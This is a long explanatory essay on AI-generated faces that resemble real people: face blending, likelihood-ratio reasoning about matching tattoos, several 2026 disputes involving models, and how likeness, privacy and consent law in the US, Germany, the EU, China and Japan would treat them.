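Chinese news reports in 2026 have used the term *ronglian*, or face blending, for a generated face that borrows features from real people without matching any of them exactly. 新华网's *多位演员呼吁关注AI短剧融脸* (2026), which carries a text by the state broadcaster CCTV, says the software extracts fragments such as facial features, face shape and expression from large amounts of training data and fuses them into a new face. This description is loose, since a generator does not store separate facial features, and it conflates two different situations.

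Nobody is recognisable in a face that draws on millions of people. A face that someone deliberately blends from two or three people is another matter, and the face embeddings from the previous section show why. The embeddings of two strangers are nearly at right angles to each other, with a cosine similarity near 0. If a user averages n such embeddings and generates a face that fits the average perfectly, its similarity to each of the n people is 1/√n:

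- two people: 0.71
- four people: 0.50
- ten people: 0.32
- 10,000 people: 0.01

A blend of two people's faces can strongly resemble both of them, and a blend of ten may still faintly resemble each of them. The generated picture never fits the average perfectly, so real similarity scores would be lower.

In a New Zealand dispute in June 2026, the model Elijah Timmins-Scanlon said that a picture posted by the clothing brand Huffer blended his face with another model's. He and his brother had both modelled for Huffer. The company's managing director, Kate Berry, called any likeness a "coincidence" and would not say whether the picture was AI-generated, according to The Spinoff's *Huffer, the AI accusation and the question that remains* (2026). If it was not, the man in it is another person who looks like Timmins-Scanlon. If it was, Huffer's existing photographs of both brothers would have made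 blending easy, but they don't show that it happened.

### How a tattoo changes the odds

Chance can produce a similar face, but it has no reason to put a particular tattoo on the neck. A likelihood ratio expresses how much such a detail counts:

likelihood ratio = probability of the detail if someone copied the person ÷ probability of the detail if nobody did

The odds of copying before the detail came to light are then multiplied by the ratio. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one catalogue face in 100 is copied from a professional model, so the odds are 1 to 99. A copied face will nearly always match some model, and an invented face does so 1% of the time, as in the first row of the table. A match therefore has a ratio of about 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 and raises the odds to 100 to 99, or roughly even.

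Suppose the face also has the model's tattoo, in the same place. Copying software might reproduce a tattoo half the time. An invented man might have a similar tattoo there one time in 1,000. The ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 500, and the odds rise to about 500 to 1.

If copying were much rarer, say one face in 10,000, the same evidence would give odds of only about 5 to 1. So the result depends on how common copying is, which nobody knows. Still, a matching tattoo is much stronger evidence than a matching face.

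There is little data on how often generators draw tattoos that nobody requested. In *Your Tattoos Could Protect You From AI Deepfake Videos...For Now*, Mcgrath (2026) reports that 22% of people in the United States have more than one tattoo. A tattoo in one particular place is far rarer, and fashion retailers have little reason to ask for one. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Dartmouth College, told Mcgrath that AI video programs have trouble with fine detail, including tattoos, and that he expects this to improve soon. At present, a copied tattoo may come out blurred or vanish, so its absence does not rule out copying.

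The same reasoning applies to moles, with smaller numbers. If an invented face has a mole in a given spot one time in 50, two matching moles would occur by chance about one time in 2,500. Freckles are much weaker evidence, because they are common and users often ask for them.

People who spot a lookalike tend to list the features that match and pass over those that don't, which inflates the ratio. A matching tattoo is evidence against chance, but it doesn't distinguish copying from memorisation, because a generator that had memorised a man could reproduce his tattoo along with his face. If the face, pose, clothes and lighting all match one particular photograph, someone probably gave the generator that photograph. Memorisation could produce the same result only if the photograph was heavily duplicated in the training data.

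In August 2026, a Chinese blogger called Zhou Baizi, who runs a women's clothing shop, accused an underwear seller of taking her product photographs and replacing the skirts with its underwear. In several pictures, the pose, top and hair closely matched her originals, according to 紫牛新闻's *博主吐槽被商家AI“融脸”成内裤广告模特，涉事店铺已下架相关图片及商品* (2026), a report from the Yangtse Evening Post in Nanjing. After she complained, the shop cropped the face out of some pictures but kept the body. Zhang Yonghui, a lawyer consulted by the newspaper, recommended a forensic examination to establish whether the pictures had a common source, because traces of AI editing are hard to see. The shop's customer service said it did not know about the matter, and no court has ruled on it.

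A brand that says it used only a written request can also cheaply estimate the bottom half of the ratio by running the same request on the same generator several hundred times, without any reference image. If the tattoo or the face never reappears, the brand's explanation becomes very hard to believe. The brand's files would be better evidence, because the project history normally shows which pictures someone uploaded.

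### Life8

On 17 July 2026 the Taiwanese model Lin Guan-yi posted a video about pictures on the website of Life8, a clothing brand he had never worked for. A friend had told him the man in them looked like him. Lin first took it for an ordinary resemblance, but then noticed the man had one single and one double eyelid, as Lin had before surgery, and a tattoo on the right side of the neck like his own. The pose was also one he often uses at work, according to 三立娛樂星聞's *Life8被抓包AI盜臉男模遭炎上！官方回應破綻百出「第一句就0分」急改口* (2026), a report on a Taiwanese entertainment news site.

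Life8 answered about half an hour later. The ETtoday article *男模爆遭Life8用AI生成商品照 品牌一句話網氣炸炎上* (柯, 2026) quoted the reply, in which the brand apologised for the distress, said that AI had generated the picture from instructions, and denied that the picture showed any particular person. Life8 also said that it had not deliberately used anyone's photographs or data and had stopped using the picture. Commenters asked what instruction could have produced the tattoo. Life8 then wrote under one of Lin's Instagram posts that it had messaged him about his portrait rights and licensing. Many readers took this as an admission, but a company may offer a licence simply to end a dispute.

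No one disputes that AI generated the picture, or that Life8 published it, withdrew it and apologised. Lin's account of the tattoo and the eyelids rests on his comparison, which viewers could check against the pictures. The use of his photographs remains an allegation.

The evidence against chance is still strong. The neck tattoo alone is much more likely if the face was based on Lin than if the resemblance is a coincidence, and the eyelids suggest pictures from before his operation. The generator may have memorised his face, but that is less likely because Lin is a working model rather than a star. ETtoday also described many "clones" of Lin on the site. A generator given only a written request usually draws a somewhat different man each time, so a face that stays the same across a product range suggests a fixed reference picture. That picture could itself have been generated, but its tattoo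 would still need explaining.

The most plausible explanation for this evidence is that someone used a photograph of Lin somewhere in the process, but the evidence does not show who. The brand denied only deliberate use, so its denial would still be true if a supplier or an employee had taken a picture from the web without asking whose it was.

### Kieback

Melanie Kieback, the Berlin model who found her "AI twin" in a fashion advertisement, has less evidence than Lin. Besides the marks on her face and the jeans and boots, TVOvermind listed a grey T-shirt, a white skirt and a black jacket, so more than one outfit seems to have matched. According to the Daily Dot, Kieback herself pointed out that the generated woman's face was slightly altered and that the woman did not have the mullet Kieback wore in the photographs.

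None of these details identifies a person as strongly as a tattoo would. Grey jeans with black boots are ordinary, and a fashion brand might well request freckles. The bump on the nose is more distinctive. The strongest evidence is that the details appear together, because a chance lookalike would have no reason to wear the clothes Kieback wore in one set of photographs. If the outfits match as closely as she says, the simplest explanation is that someone gave the generator those pictures and asked for different hair.

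She also had more than half a million Instagram followers and many photographs online that anyone could copy. The brand remains unnamed, so there is no response from it to compare with her version of events.

### Qihai

The third case concerns an AI-generated drama, not an advertisement. In March 2026 the Chinese model Qihai found that *Peach Blossom Hairpin* had a villain who looked like her. CCTV quoted her as saying that the proportions of the features and even the moles matched closely, though on careful inspection the face was not quite hers. She appears to be the model whom AFP interviewed in April as Christine Li. A commentary in the magazine New Weekly (新周刊), *一觉醒来，我成了AI短剧里人人喊打的反派？* (2026), gives her account name as Qihai Christine, and the details agree.

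Li told AFP that the makers had obviously used a specific set of photographs she had taken two years earlier and posted on social media. A stylist who specialises in traditional Chinese dress said the same drama had turned him into her character's husband. RTÉ's *'Clearly me'* reported that AFP saw the original photographs of both and found a strong resemblance to the characters. Newsgd's *Outcry over AI images in drama series* reported that other bloggers also complained, about costumes and make-up as well as faces.

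Several people recognised themselves in the drama, which matters because one lookalike could be chance, but two who had both posted photographs of themselves are much harder to explain that way. Hongguo, the platform that showed the drama, removed it because the creator had not provided sufficient proof that it complied with the rules on facial images. The removal did not establish that anyone's photographs had been used, and the producer had not confirmed using any at that point. Zhao Zhanling, a Beijing lawyer, said that producers in such disputes often claim coincidence. Qihai has sued over the drama. The court had not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *丑狐疑似融脸模特七海* (2026), a report from the Jiangsu outlet Litchi News (荔枝新闻).

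In November viewers saw her again in the villain of another AI drama, *Ugly Fox* (丑狐). Qihai said that most villains and clowns in AI dramas now look about 80% like her because her face has become part of the generators' data. 新周刊 says that a request such as "model with a mole on her face" will produce endless new versions of her.

The evidence here is much weaker. The 80% figure is her impression, and the commentary describes no test of the request, though anyone could run one. The memorisation experiments give little reason to think that one set of photographs of a moderately known person would appear in generated images so easily. Viewers who have just read about a stolen face are also more likely to see it in the next villain.

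Chance does not easily explain a large number of close matches either. If 1,000 AI dramas each had a villain of her sex, age group and ethnicity, a false match rate of one in 10,000 would give 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 expected matches with her. If face-matching software found her in several dramas, a more likely explanation than chance would be that producers were sharing a saved character or a small fine-tuning file. No one has published such a comparison.

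The cause matters to Qihai because she wants her features removed. Her lawyer, Zhao Yijie, told Litchi News that Chinese law does not support a claim against infringements that have not happened yet, that each new drama requires a new lawsuit that takes about a year, and that they cannot demand to inspect companies' databases. If the face is in a generator, removing it may also be technically difficult. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that cut out the parts of Stable Diffusion responsible for a memorised picture. The original caption then no longer produced the picture, but a slight change to the numbers that represent the caption brought it back. If the source is a photograph or a shared file on a producer's computer, deleting it would be easy, but she would first have to find out who has it.

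## When a generated face counts as a particular person

A woman who recognises herself in an AI-generated advertisement can rely on the right in her likeness only if a court accepts that the picture shows her. Photographs seldom raise this problem, because the person shown stood in front of the camera. A generated face can look like her even though nobody copied her, or be generated from her photographs without looking much like her. Judges developed most of the rules in disputes over drawings, mannequins and film-star lookalikes, before image generators existed.

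To compare the rules, suppose a shoe retailer asks an image generator for "a friendly woman of about thirty with freckles", without giving it a reference image, and uses the result in an advertisement on its website. Several friends of Jana, a physiotherapist in Cologne, think she has started modelling and congratulate her. Strangers who have seen the advertisement don't notice a resemblance when they meet her. Nobody at the retailer has heard of Jana, and nobody knows whether her holiday photographs were in the training data.

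### Human doubles in New York

In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, an unknown young woman whose portrait a company had printed about 25,000 times to advertise flour. After a public outcry, the legislature passed a statute in 1903 that forbids using a living person's "name, portrait or picture" for advertising without written consent. Its criminal provision has not changed since, according to *A Historical Retrospective on New York's Right of Publicity Law* (2018), and a companion section lets the person sue.

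Courts have read "portrait or picture" broadly enough to cover a mannequin made in the plaintiff's likeness, a drawing of a boxer with Muhammad Ali's features, and a film poster whose artist started from an actress's appearance and changed it slightly.

In 1983 the fashion house Christian Dior ran a series of advertisements about three fictional socialites. One picture, by the photographer Richard Avedon, showed a wedding at which Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis seemed to be a guest. Onassis never let anyone use her name or picture to sell products, so the advertising agency had hired Barbara Reynolds, a congressman's appointments secretary who looked remarkably like her. Onassis won an injunction in *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984). Judge Edward Greenfield accepted that a photograph may depict only the person before the lens, but held that the statutory phrase "portrait or picture" also covers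 a close and deliberate resemblance to someone else. Otherwise an advertiser whom a star had turned down could hire a double. Reynolds objected that nobody could stop her using her own face. Greenfield replied that she could use the resemblance at parties, on television and in plays, but not in an advertisement contrived to make her look like Onassis.

A federal judge in New York was less sure a year later, in *Allen v. National Video* (1985). A video rental chain had advertised its membership card with Phil Boroff, a lookalike of the film director Woody Allen. Cassettes of Allen's films lay on the counter in front of him, and the woman behind it appeared to gasp at seeing a celebrity. The defendants admitted the resemblance but said he was playing a devoted fan who enjoyed being treated like a star. Judge Constance Baker Motley thought a recognisable drawing would have been an easy case,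 because a drawing exists only to represent something. But Boroff was a living person with a right to his own face, so she faced the "almost metaphysical question" of when one person's face legally becomes another's.

She decided the case under the federal Lanham Act instead. Section 43(a) covers false endorsement, which means making consumers wrongly believe that someone backs a product. Allen won because consumers were likely to think that he had endorsed the chain or was otherwise involved with it. One version of the advertisement credited a lookalike agency in small print, and the others had no disclaimer. Allen won again in *Allen v. Men's World Outlet* (1988), over a clothing advertisement with Boroff. The court in that case also used the Lanham Act and left the New York portrait claim undecided.

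Motley's reason for hesitating does not apply to a generated face, since there is no Boroff whose own face needs protecting, and this helps Jana. However, Motley's reasoning about drawings assumes that the drawing has a subject. The retailer would reply that its picture has no subject and merely resembles Jana, as a passer-by might. In all the New York disputes above, the advertiser or artist had the plaintiff in mind, so they do not clearly settle a case like Jana's, where nobody did.

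### A voice and a robot

Two California cases involved imitations that did not use the plaintiff's face. Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler for a car commercial, but she refused. The agency had permission to use a song she had recorded, and it hired one of her former backing singers to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court held that this did not breach California's publicity statute, section 3344, because the voice in the commercial was the other singer's and "likeness" in the statute meant a visual image. But the court held that Midler had a claim under common law, the law that judges make case by case, because sellers may not deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

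*White v. Samsung* (1992) concerned a humorous advertisement set in the future. It showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on the television show *Wheel of Fortune*, where Vanna White turned the letters. The same appeals court held that a robot with mechanical features was not White's "likeness" under section 3344, but let her pursue a common-law publicity claim because an advertiser can exploit someone's identity without using her name or face. The law firm FKKS notes that she could also pursue a false endorsement claim. Judge Alex Kozinski objected in a 1993 dissent that the ruling would let celebrities control anything that reminded the public of them.

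The American claims differ in what the picture has to do:

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | How courts treated imitations | Need she be famous? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Portrait or picture", New York | The picture represents her and someone can recognise her in it | A double counted in *Onassis*; both *Allen* rulings left the point open | No |
| "Likeness", California section 3344 | A visual image of her, which the advertiser used knowingly | Neither Midler's imitated voice nor White's robot counted | No |
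| Common-law publicity, California | The advertiser took her identity, by whatever means | The voice and the robot could both count | Not formally, but an imitation works only if people know the original |
| False endorsement, Lanham Act | Consumers are likely to believe that she backs the product | A double counted in both *Allen* cases | In practice, yes |

Under the common-law claim, the surroundings can matter more than the face. A generated woman turning letters beside a game board might evoke White even if her features were quite different. Melanie Kieback's jeans and boots cannot evoke her in the same way because ordinary shoppers do not associate those clothes with her. The clothes may still help to prove that someone copied her photographs.

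### People who are not famous

New York law can protect people who are not famous, even when their faces are not visible. In 1977 a photographer took pictures of Susan Cohen and her daughter bathing in a stream, then sold one to a company that used it in magazine advertisements. Cohen's husband recognised them in the magazine. According to Lexplug's case brief *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts*, New York's highest court ruled in 1984 that a photograph can be someone's "portrait or picture" without showing her face, provided that people could identify her from the photograph itself.

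This helps a model whose photograph a retailer has edited. Francheska Pujols, for example, alleges that Rainbow started from pictures she had posed for. If she proves it, the remaining question is whether people can still recognise her. Jana's case is harder because, as Motley pointed out in *Allen*, rulings like *Cohen* concerned photographs that everyone agreed were of the plaintiff. Those rulings establish that recognition by a few people can be enough, but not that a generated lookalike is a picture of the person recognised.

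Jana would do no better under the other American claims. The California statute requires knowing use, and the retailer had never heard of her. False endorsement depends on what shoppers believe, and shoppers who don't know Jana cannot think that she recommends the shoes. Working models fall somewhere between Jana and Woody Allen in how well shoppers know them. Kieback has a large online following, so she could at least argue that some of a fashion brand's customers know her face. A catalogue model whose face is familiar but whose name nobody knows would have a harder time claiming false endorsement.

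### Germany: portraits and doubles

Section 22 of the German statute of 1907, known as the KUG, contains the consent rule. Section 23 lists exceptions, such as pictures of contemporary history and pictures that serve a higher interest of art, but an advertisement for shoes would rarely qualify.

In Germany, a person counts as recognisable if acquaintances can identify them. The Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, accepted in 1979 that a goalkeeper could be recognisable in an advertisement that showed him from behind. Editing a photograph does not remove the need for consent. According to *Kommerzielle Verwendung bearbeiteter oder künstlich generierter Fotografien* (2025), a paper by the German parliament's research service, the person shown can object to the publication of an altered photograph unless the changes are trivial side effects of reproduction. The Federal Constitutional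 Court considers it irrelevant whether the editor meant well or whether viewers find the result flattering, because people assume that a photograph shows how someone really looks.

The Federal Court of Justice applied a different test to doubles in 2022, in a case about posters for a Tina Turner tribute show that pictured a singer who resembled her. The court held that a picture of a double counts as the star's portrait if it gives a substantial part of the audience the deceptively real impression that it shows the star herself. Turner still lost because the producers could rely on artistic freedom, a defence that would be much harder to use in advertising for an ordinary product such as shoes.

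Lawyers disagree about how the KUG applies to generated pictures. Dicke's *Deepfakes und das Persönlichkeitsrecht* (2025) examines doubles and deepfakes (realistic generated imitations) as separate problems under the statute. Those who think it covers deepfakes argue that it protects a person's outward appearance in any medium, so the technique should not matter. Others argue that a portrait has to depict someone, and a deepfake records nobody's actual appearance. If they are right, victims would have to rely on Germany's general right of personality, a broader right that judges developed from the constitution and apply by weighing the interests on each side.

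With a digital replica, the first argument seems stronger to me than the second, because a painter's portrait need not record a real moment either. The objection has more force for Jana, since nobody set out to depict her. The two recognition tests also point to different results in her case. If the advertisement counts as a portrait like the goalkeeper's, recognition by her friends would be enough. The 2022 test depends on what the audience believes, and most of the audience has never seen her. That case concerned a world star, so the court did not need to say how the test applies to a physiotherapist.

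### Personal data and the Danish proposal

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, can also apply. It covers any information "relating to an identified or identifiable" living person, so an edited photograph of a recognisable model is personal data. Publishing it requires a legal basis, such as her consent.

For a generated lookalike, the difficult words in the definition of personal data are "relating to". In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The shoe advertisement's content is an invented woman, and its purpose has nothing to do with Jana. Her best argument is the effect, because her friends now believe that she sells shoes. The retailer can answer that this reading is too broad, since it would make every picture of a stranger personal data about everyone who looks like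 her.

Identifiability also depends on who holds the picture and what means they could reasonably use to identify the person. The retailer has only an unnamed face until Jana complains, but then it learns that her friends recognise her in it, which makes the picture harder to treat as anonymous. If the advertisement is her personal data, she can ask the retailer to erase it. The retailer could not rely on the fact that she never modelled for it, because an untrue picture can still be personal data.

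From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires those who use AI to produce deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Its definition of a deepfake also relies on resemblance. The German parliament's research service quotes it as covering content that noticeably resembles real persons, objects or places and would wrongly appear genuine. The definition does not require copying, so an accidental lookalike could arguably fall under it. But the duty is only to label the picture, so it would not give Jana a right to forbid it.

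Denmark had no special rule on manipulated pictures when the German research service finished its survey in January 2025. That summer the Danish government proposed adding one to the country's copyright act. It would ban publishing realistic, digitally generated imitations of a person's physical characteristics, such as face or voice, without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death and apply to everyone, famous or not, with exceptions for satire and parody. The government planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026. Anyone relying on it should first check whether parliament has passed it, and in what form.

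If Jana were Danish, the proposal would mean she did not have to argue over whether a generated picture is a portrait. It might not solve her main difficulty, because "imitation" suggests that someone or something imitated her. A court could read the word to cover any realistic resemblance, but then a retailer that published such a face would breach the rule even if it had no way to connect the face with anyone.

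### China: who has to recognise the person

Article 1018 of the Chinese Civil Code defines a portrait as the external image of a particular person, in any medium, by which others can recognise that person. The definition is not limited to the face, according to *人格标识商品化权研究*, a study of commercial rights in personal features posted on the China Trademark Association's website. Article 1019 expressly forbids infringing portrait rights by forging someone's image with information technology.

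Recognisability causes most trouble when somebody has removed the face. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled on an app that offered creators' videos as templates and let users put other faces on them. The court found no breach of portrait rights, because what was left of the creators did not identify them. But it found that the company had breached their personal information rights by processing their faces without consent. A model whose face somebody had replaced, like Shereen Wu, could therefore lose a portrait claim and still win a personal information claim.

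Judges usually decide such disputes by "holistic assessment", which means weighing all the features of the picture together. Ruan (2026), in *Determining Identifiability of Portraits in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this leaves too much to the individual judge and ignores the fact that portrait rights protect several different interests. Ruan proposes a separate test for each:

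- Dignity: it is enough that the person recognises herself.
- Identity: people who know her must be able to conclude with confidence that the picture can only be her.
- Commercial value: the general public must recognise her at first glance, without a photograph of her beside the picture.

Under Ruan's scheme, Jana would pass the first test and fail the third. Her friends' congratulations suggest that she would also pass the second, if they were certain it was her and had not just noticed a resemblance. The scheme therefore accounts for a case in which friends and strangers disagree, and it explains why a person might deserve protection from embarrassment without being entitled to a star's fee.

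The strictest test, recognition by the public, suits working models less well. They earn money from their faces, but the public can rarely identify them, so many would have no protection for the interest that advertising exploits. A fairer test might be whether people who hire models would recognise them. The loosest test, self-recognition, could protect too many people. An invented face can match dozens of people in a country the size of Germany, and each of them could have a grievance against the same advertisement. A court would need some further condition, such as evidence that the maker used that person's pictures.

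### Japan: when copying matters

Japanese law protects a person's face through two rights. Taichi Kakinuma's 2021 doctoral thesis at Kobe University, *AI技術を利用して自動生成した人物肖像の利用による権利侵害*, concludes that copying matters to only one of them. The portrait right protects personal feelings and dignity, and a use infringes it when it goes beyond what people must tolerate in society. The right of publicity protects the power of a name or face to attract customers. Japan's Supreme Court defined it in a 2012 case over a magazine article on dieting that was illustrated with photographs of the pop duo Pink Lady. The duo lost, but the court named advertising as one of the uses that infringe the right.

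Kakinuma's 2022 article *AI技術により自動生成した人物肖像の利用による狭義の肖像権侵害* proposes six factors for deciding whether a generated face infringes the portrait right:

1. whether the generated face and the real one are the same
2. how strong the connection is between the real person and the picture
3. how the advertiser uses the picture
4. whether the advertiser acted intentionally or carelessly
5. whether the photographs in the training data were taken unlawfully
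6. whether a notice says that the picture is AI-generated

Under the second factor, Kakinuma considers the connection strong if the training data shows only one or two people, weak if it shows ten thousand, and absent if it includes no pictures of the person. One could object that even without her pictures in the data, viewers will take the image for the real person and she will feel just as exposed. Kakinuma replies by comparing the case to that of an illustrator who draws an imaginary person and happens to produce a real person's face. He argues that holding the illustrator liable would restrict free expression and business too much, and he sees no reason to treat a generator differently.

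Kakinuma's example is close to Jana's case. A clothing company trains a generator on pictures of about 10,000 people from the web and uses a generated man to model its clothes, with a notice that he is AI-generated. A real man, Mr Fujita, looks just like him, and a few of Fujita's photographs were in the training data. Kakinuma finds no infringement, because the connection is weak and the use harmless. He would find infringement if the company had labelled the same face as a sex offender's. The company should then have compared the face with its training data, and it would have found Fujita.

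In Kakinuma's view, a generated face can infringe a person's right of publicity even if it has no connection to that person beyond resemblance. He compares the right to patent law, under which an inventor can infringe a patent without having seen the earlier invention, whereas copyright law requires copying. A face that attracts customers does so regardless of how it was made. He also extends the right beyond celebrities to anyone whose face attracts customers.

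In practice, however, it still matters whether the person was in the training data, because liability requires fault. A company has to compare a generated face with the training data before using it in an advertisement, but it can't be expected to check every face in the world. If the person isn't in the data, the comparison would have found nothing, so skipping it caused no harm. Kakinuma gives the example of a little-known local pop idol whose double appears in a clothing advertisement. The company would not be liable if she was not in the data and nobody there recognised her, but it would be liable if an employee who followed the local idol scene recognised her and the company used the face knowingly.

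Jana's face does not attract customers, so she can rely only on her portrait right, and that claim looks weak. Her claim may become stronger after she complains, because a retailer that then keeps the picture online does so knowingly. A notice that the face is artificial would help the retailer only a little. Kakinuma gives such a notice no weight in publicity claims, because a star's face may attract customers even if they know it is artificial.

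Advertisers today would struggle to make the comparison he requires. His clothing company trained its own generator and could look through the training pictures, but a retailer that pays for a commercial generator usually cannot. The retailer can check its own reference images, and that may be the sensible modern version of the duty. The number of people in the data is also a crude measure of connection, because a catalogue model whose pictures are heavily duplicated can be closely connected to a generated face even in an enormous collection.

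### Friends' eyes and match scores

All these laws depend on whether people recognise someone, and a match score can give the opposite result. The Cohens' photograph showed no faces to compare, and White's robot would have matched nobody, yet the law could connect both with real people.

A high score does not show on its own that the face came from Jana's pictures, because she may be one of the chance matches. A low score does not prove her friends wrong either, because scores match human judgement only loosely.

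Friends and strangers see faces differently. In a 2011 experiment, Rob Jenkins and colleagues gave people 40 photographs and asked them to make one pile for each person shown. The photographs showed only two women, both Dutch celebrities. British participants who did not know them typically made seven or eight piles, while Dutch participants usually made two. Jana's friends may therefore be seeing something real that strangers miss.

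Friends are easily led, though, especially if someone shows them the advertisement next to Jana's photograph and asks whether it is her. A better test would show 20 acquaintances eight generated women of the same type, including the one from the advertisement, and ask whether they recognize anyone. If 15 name Jana for the face in the advertisement and nobody names her for the other seven, the result is hard to dismiss. If they name her for three different faces, freckles and a friendly smile probably explain the resemblance.

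False endorsement needs a different test because it depends on the opinion of shoppers, not friends. Lawyers in American cases often commission a survey with a control group. Suppose 200 shoppers see the advertisement and 24 (12%) believe a particular real woman endorses the shoes. Another 200 see the same advertisement with a different generated face, and 6 (3%) name the same woman. The face then accounts for about 9 percentage points, which judges in trademark cases would usually consider low. For Jana, both figures would be close to zero.

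## Whether a model's earlier consent covers AI pictures

Jana, the physiotherapist in Cologne, never signed anything, but a working model usually has. Even when everyone agrees that a generated picture shows the model, the advertiser can answer that she gave permission. In New York that answer can end the case. The *New York* page of Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, an online guide to state laws, explains that the law there forbids advertising use only without the person's written consent. The two sides then argue over the document she signed, which is often older than the software or copied from an older document.

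### What a release grants, clause by clause

Francheska Pujols, the New York model who is suing the retailer Rainbow, signed a "Freelance Model Waiver/Release/Indemnification Agreement" in September 2024. Rainbow relied on it in court, and The Fashion Law's *Rainbow Says Existing Model Releases Already Cover AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes the parts that matter. They are fairly ordinary:

- Use: Rainbow may use pictures of her broadly. Many releases add limits at this point.
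- Alteration: it may use them whole or in part, "composite or distorted in character or form", and "without restriction as to changes or transformations".
- Combination: it may put them into composite works, meaning pictures assembled from several others.
- Approval: Pujols gives up the right to inspect or approve the finished advertisement.
- Liability: she releases Rainbow from claims over "blurring, distortion, alteration, optical illusion, or use in composite form".

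Wording like this has protected photographers and their clients for decades. In 1975, Brooke Shields's mother signed a release that let a photographer publish pictures in which her daughter, then ten, might be "distorted in character, or form". Shields later tried to stop him from publishing nude photographs from that shoot, but New York's highest court held her to the release in *Shields v. Gross* (1983), although she could hardly have understood it as a child.

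None of the quoted clauses mentions generated pictures, digital replicas or training. The drafters had in mind edits to a photograph the model had posed for, such as removing a blemish, cropping, or perhaps adding a beach background.

### Pujols v. Rainbow Shops

Press reports disagree about when Pujols sued because she sued twice. She filed the first suit on 22 May 2026 in the New York Supreme Court, a trial court. She soon withdrew it, and her lawyer said both sides were trying to settle privately, according to PetaPixel. Inside Retail's *Will AI-generated models become the norm in retail?* dates the withdrawal to 29 May. Pujols sued again in June (index number 157543/2026), presumably because the talks had failed. On 8 July, Rainbow asked the court to dismiss the second case. The case was still pending on 27 August, when the lawyer Claire Gibson (2026) discussed it in *AI Replicas Put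 Fashion Brands at Risk*, and no ruling has surfaced since.

PetaPixel published a photograph of Pujols wearing a yellow maxi dress against a plain background, alongside an AI version in which she sits at an outdoor fruit market. She objects more strongly to other AI pictures, including one with her legs spread over a barstool and one with her head in another model's lap and a cocktail in her hand. Loeb & Loeb's *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction?* reports that, according to the complaint, at least one picture exposed undergarments she had never modelled.

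Pujols brings the New York portrait claim, a false endorsement claim under the Lanham Act, and claims for unfair competition and defamation. She wants the court to stop the use, award her damages and Rainbow's profits, and order corrective advertising. Rainbow told the New York Post that it had used its images properly and had not violated her rights. According to The Fashion Law, Rainbow's motion relies on the contract rather than on denying that it used AI.

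Rainbow's argument starts with the wording of the release, which permits changes "without restriction" and so sets no limit on how large a change can be. Its lawyers wrote that the release also "does not prohibit or restrict the defendant from using any technology", whether Photoshop or AI. The permission for composites helps Rainbow as well, because a composite usually shows a scene that never took place. Pujols gave up approval of the finished advertisements, so she accepted the risk of disliking them. Rainbow could add that by September 2024 everybody in fashion had heard of image generators, and that Pujols or an agent could have asked for a limit. New York courts have long enforced releases according to their plain language, and Rainbow wants this court to do the same.

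Pujols can answer that the release lets Rainbow crop, distort or combine photographs of her, all of which require an existing photograph. She draws this distinction in her complaint, saying that she licensed photographs from authorised shoots and certain changes to them, but not new poses, body positions or settings. The wording of the release supports her, because courts often read a general term in the light of the words around it, and the broad terms here appear alongside blurring and optical illusion, which are mishaps of photography and printing. Rainbow's reading would also mean that one fee bought every picture of Pujols the company could ever want, although a new pose used to require a new booking. A judge may hesitate to read such a large bargain into a clause about blurring.

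Pujols's best precedent is probably *Russell v. Marboro Books* (1959). Mary Jane Russell, a fashion model, had posed for Richard Avedon in a bookshop advertisement that showed her reading in bed. Her release allowed unrestricted use and waived her right to approve the result. A maker of bed sheets later got the picture and retouched it so that she seemed to be reading a notorious pornographic book. The judge reasoned that a picture changed enough in situation, background or context would "no longer be the same portrait, but a different one", and that the original consent would not cover it. Rainbow can reply that Russell had not agreed to alterations, whereas Pujols agreed to them without restriction. The ruling also came from a trial judge, so other New York judges need not follow it.

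It seems more workable to ask whether the picture shows the model doing something she did not do in front of the camera than to ask how the picture was made. AI editors typically redraw the whole picture, so a test based on technique would treat even harmless AI edits as new pictures. By the first test, Rainbow would have a good defence if it had moved Pujols, otherwise unchanged, from a white wall to a fruit market. Its defence of the barstool picture would be much weaker.

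It also matters when her permission ended. Inside Retail gives the expiry date as 15 March 2025, but PetaPixel's account suggests March 2026, when Pujols sent Rainbow a letter demanding that it stop. The quoted clauses contain no end date. If the permission had expired, it would no longer cover even the unaltered photographs, and Rainbow could not rely on the alteration clause for later uses.

On a motion to dismiss, a New York judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the release has to defeat them conclusively. If the release can reasonably be read two ways, the case continues. A win for Pujols at this stage would therefore decide little, but a win for Rainbow would encourage other retailers whose releases have similar wording.

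### New York's two consent laws

New York has passed two laws on digital replicas that might change the outcome of such disputes. One is a rule about contracts, section 5-302 of the General Obligations Law, in force since 1 January 2025. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025), a clause in a contract for someone's services is void if it meets all of these conditions:

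1. It allows a digital replica of the person in place of work they would otherwise have done in person.
2. It lacks a reasonably specific description of how the replica will be used.
3. The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica licence, with clear terms in a document the person signed, nor a union whose collective agreement deals with replicas.

Because a clause is unenforceable only if it fails on every point, a vague clause can survive if the model's lawyer negotiated it properly, and a specific clause can bind a model who had no lawyer. A vague clause also survives if the uses fit the contract and "the fundamental character of the photography" as recorded. The third condition is awkwardly worded, with one negative inside another, and the version above is the reading that makes sense of it. If the replica clause is unenforceable, the rest of the contract still stands.

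Pujols could use this law against Rainbow's defence even though it isn't among her claims. The release doesn't describe any replica, so the second condition looks easy for her to meet unless the exception applies. Rainbow would say that a generated picture of a woman in its dress has the same character as a photograph of her in its dress. Pujols would say that a picture of a woman lying in someone's lap with a cocktail differs in character from a plain product picture. She would also have to show that she had no lawyer, which seems likely for a freelance booking, but the press has not reported it.

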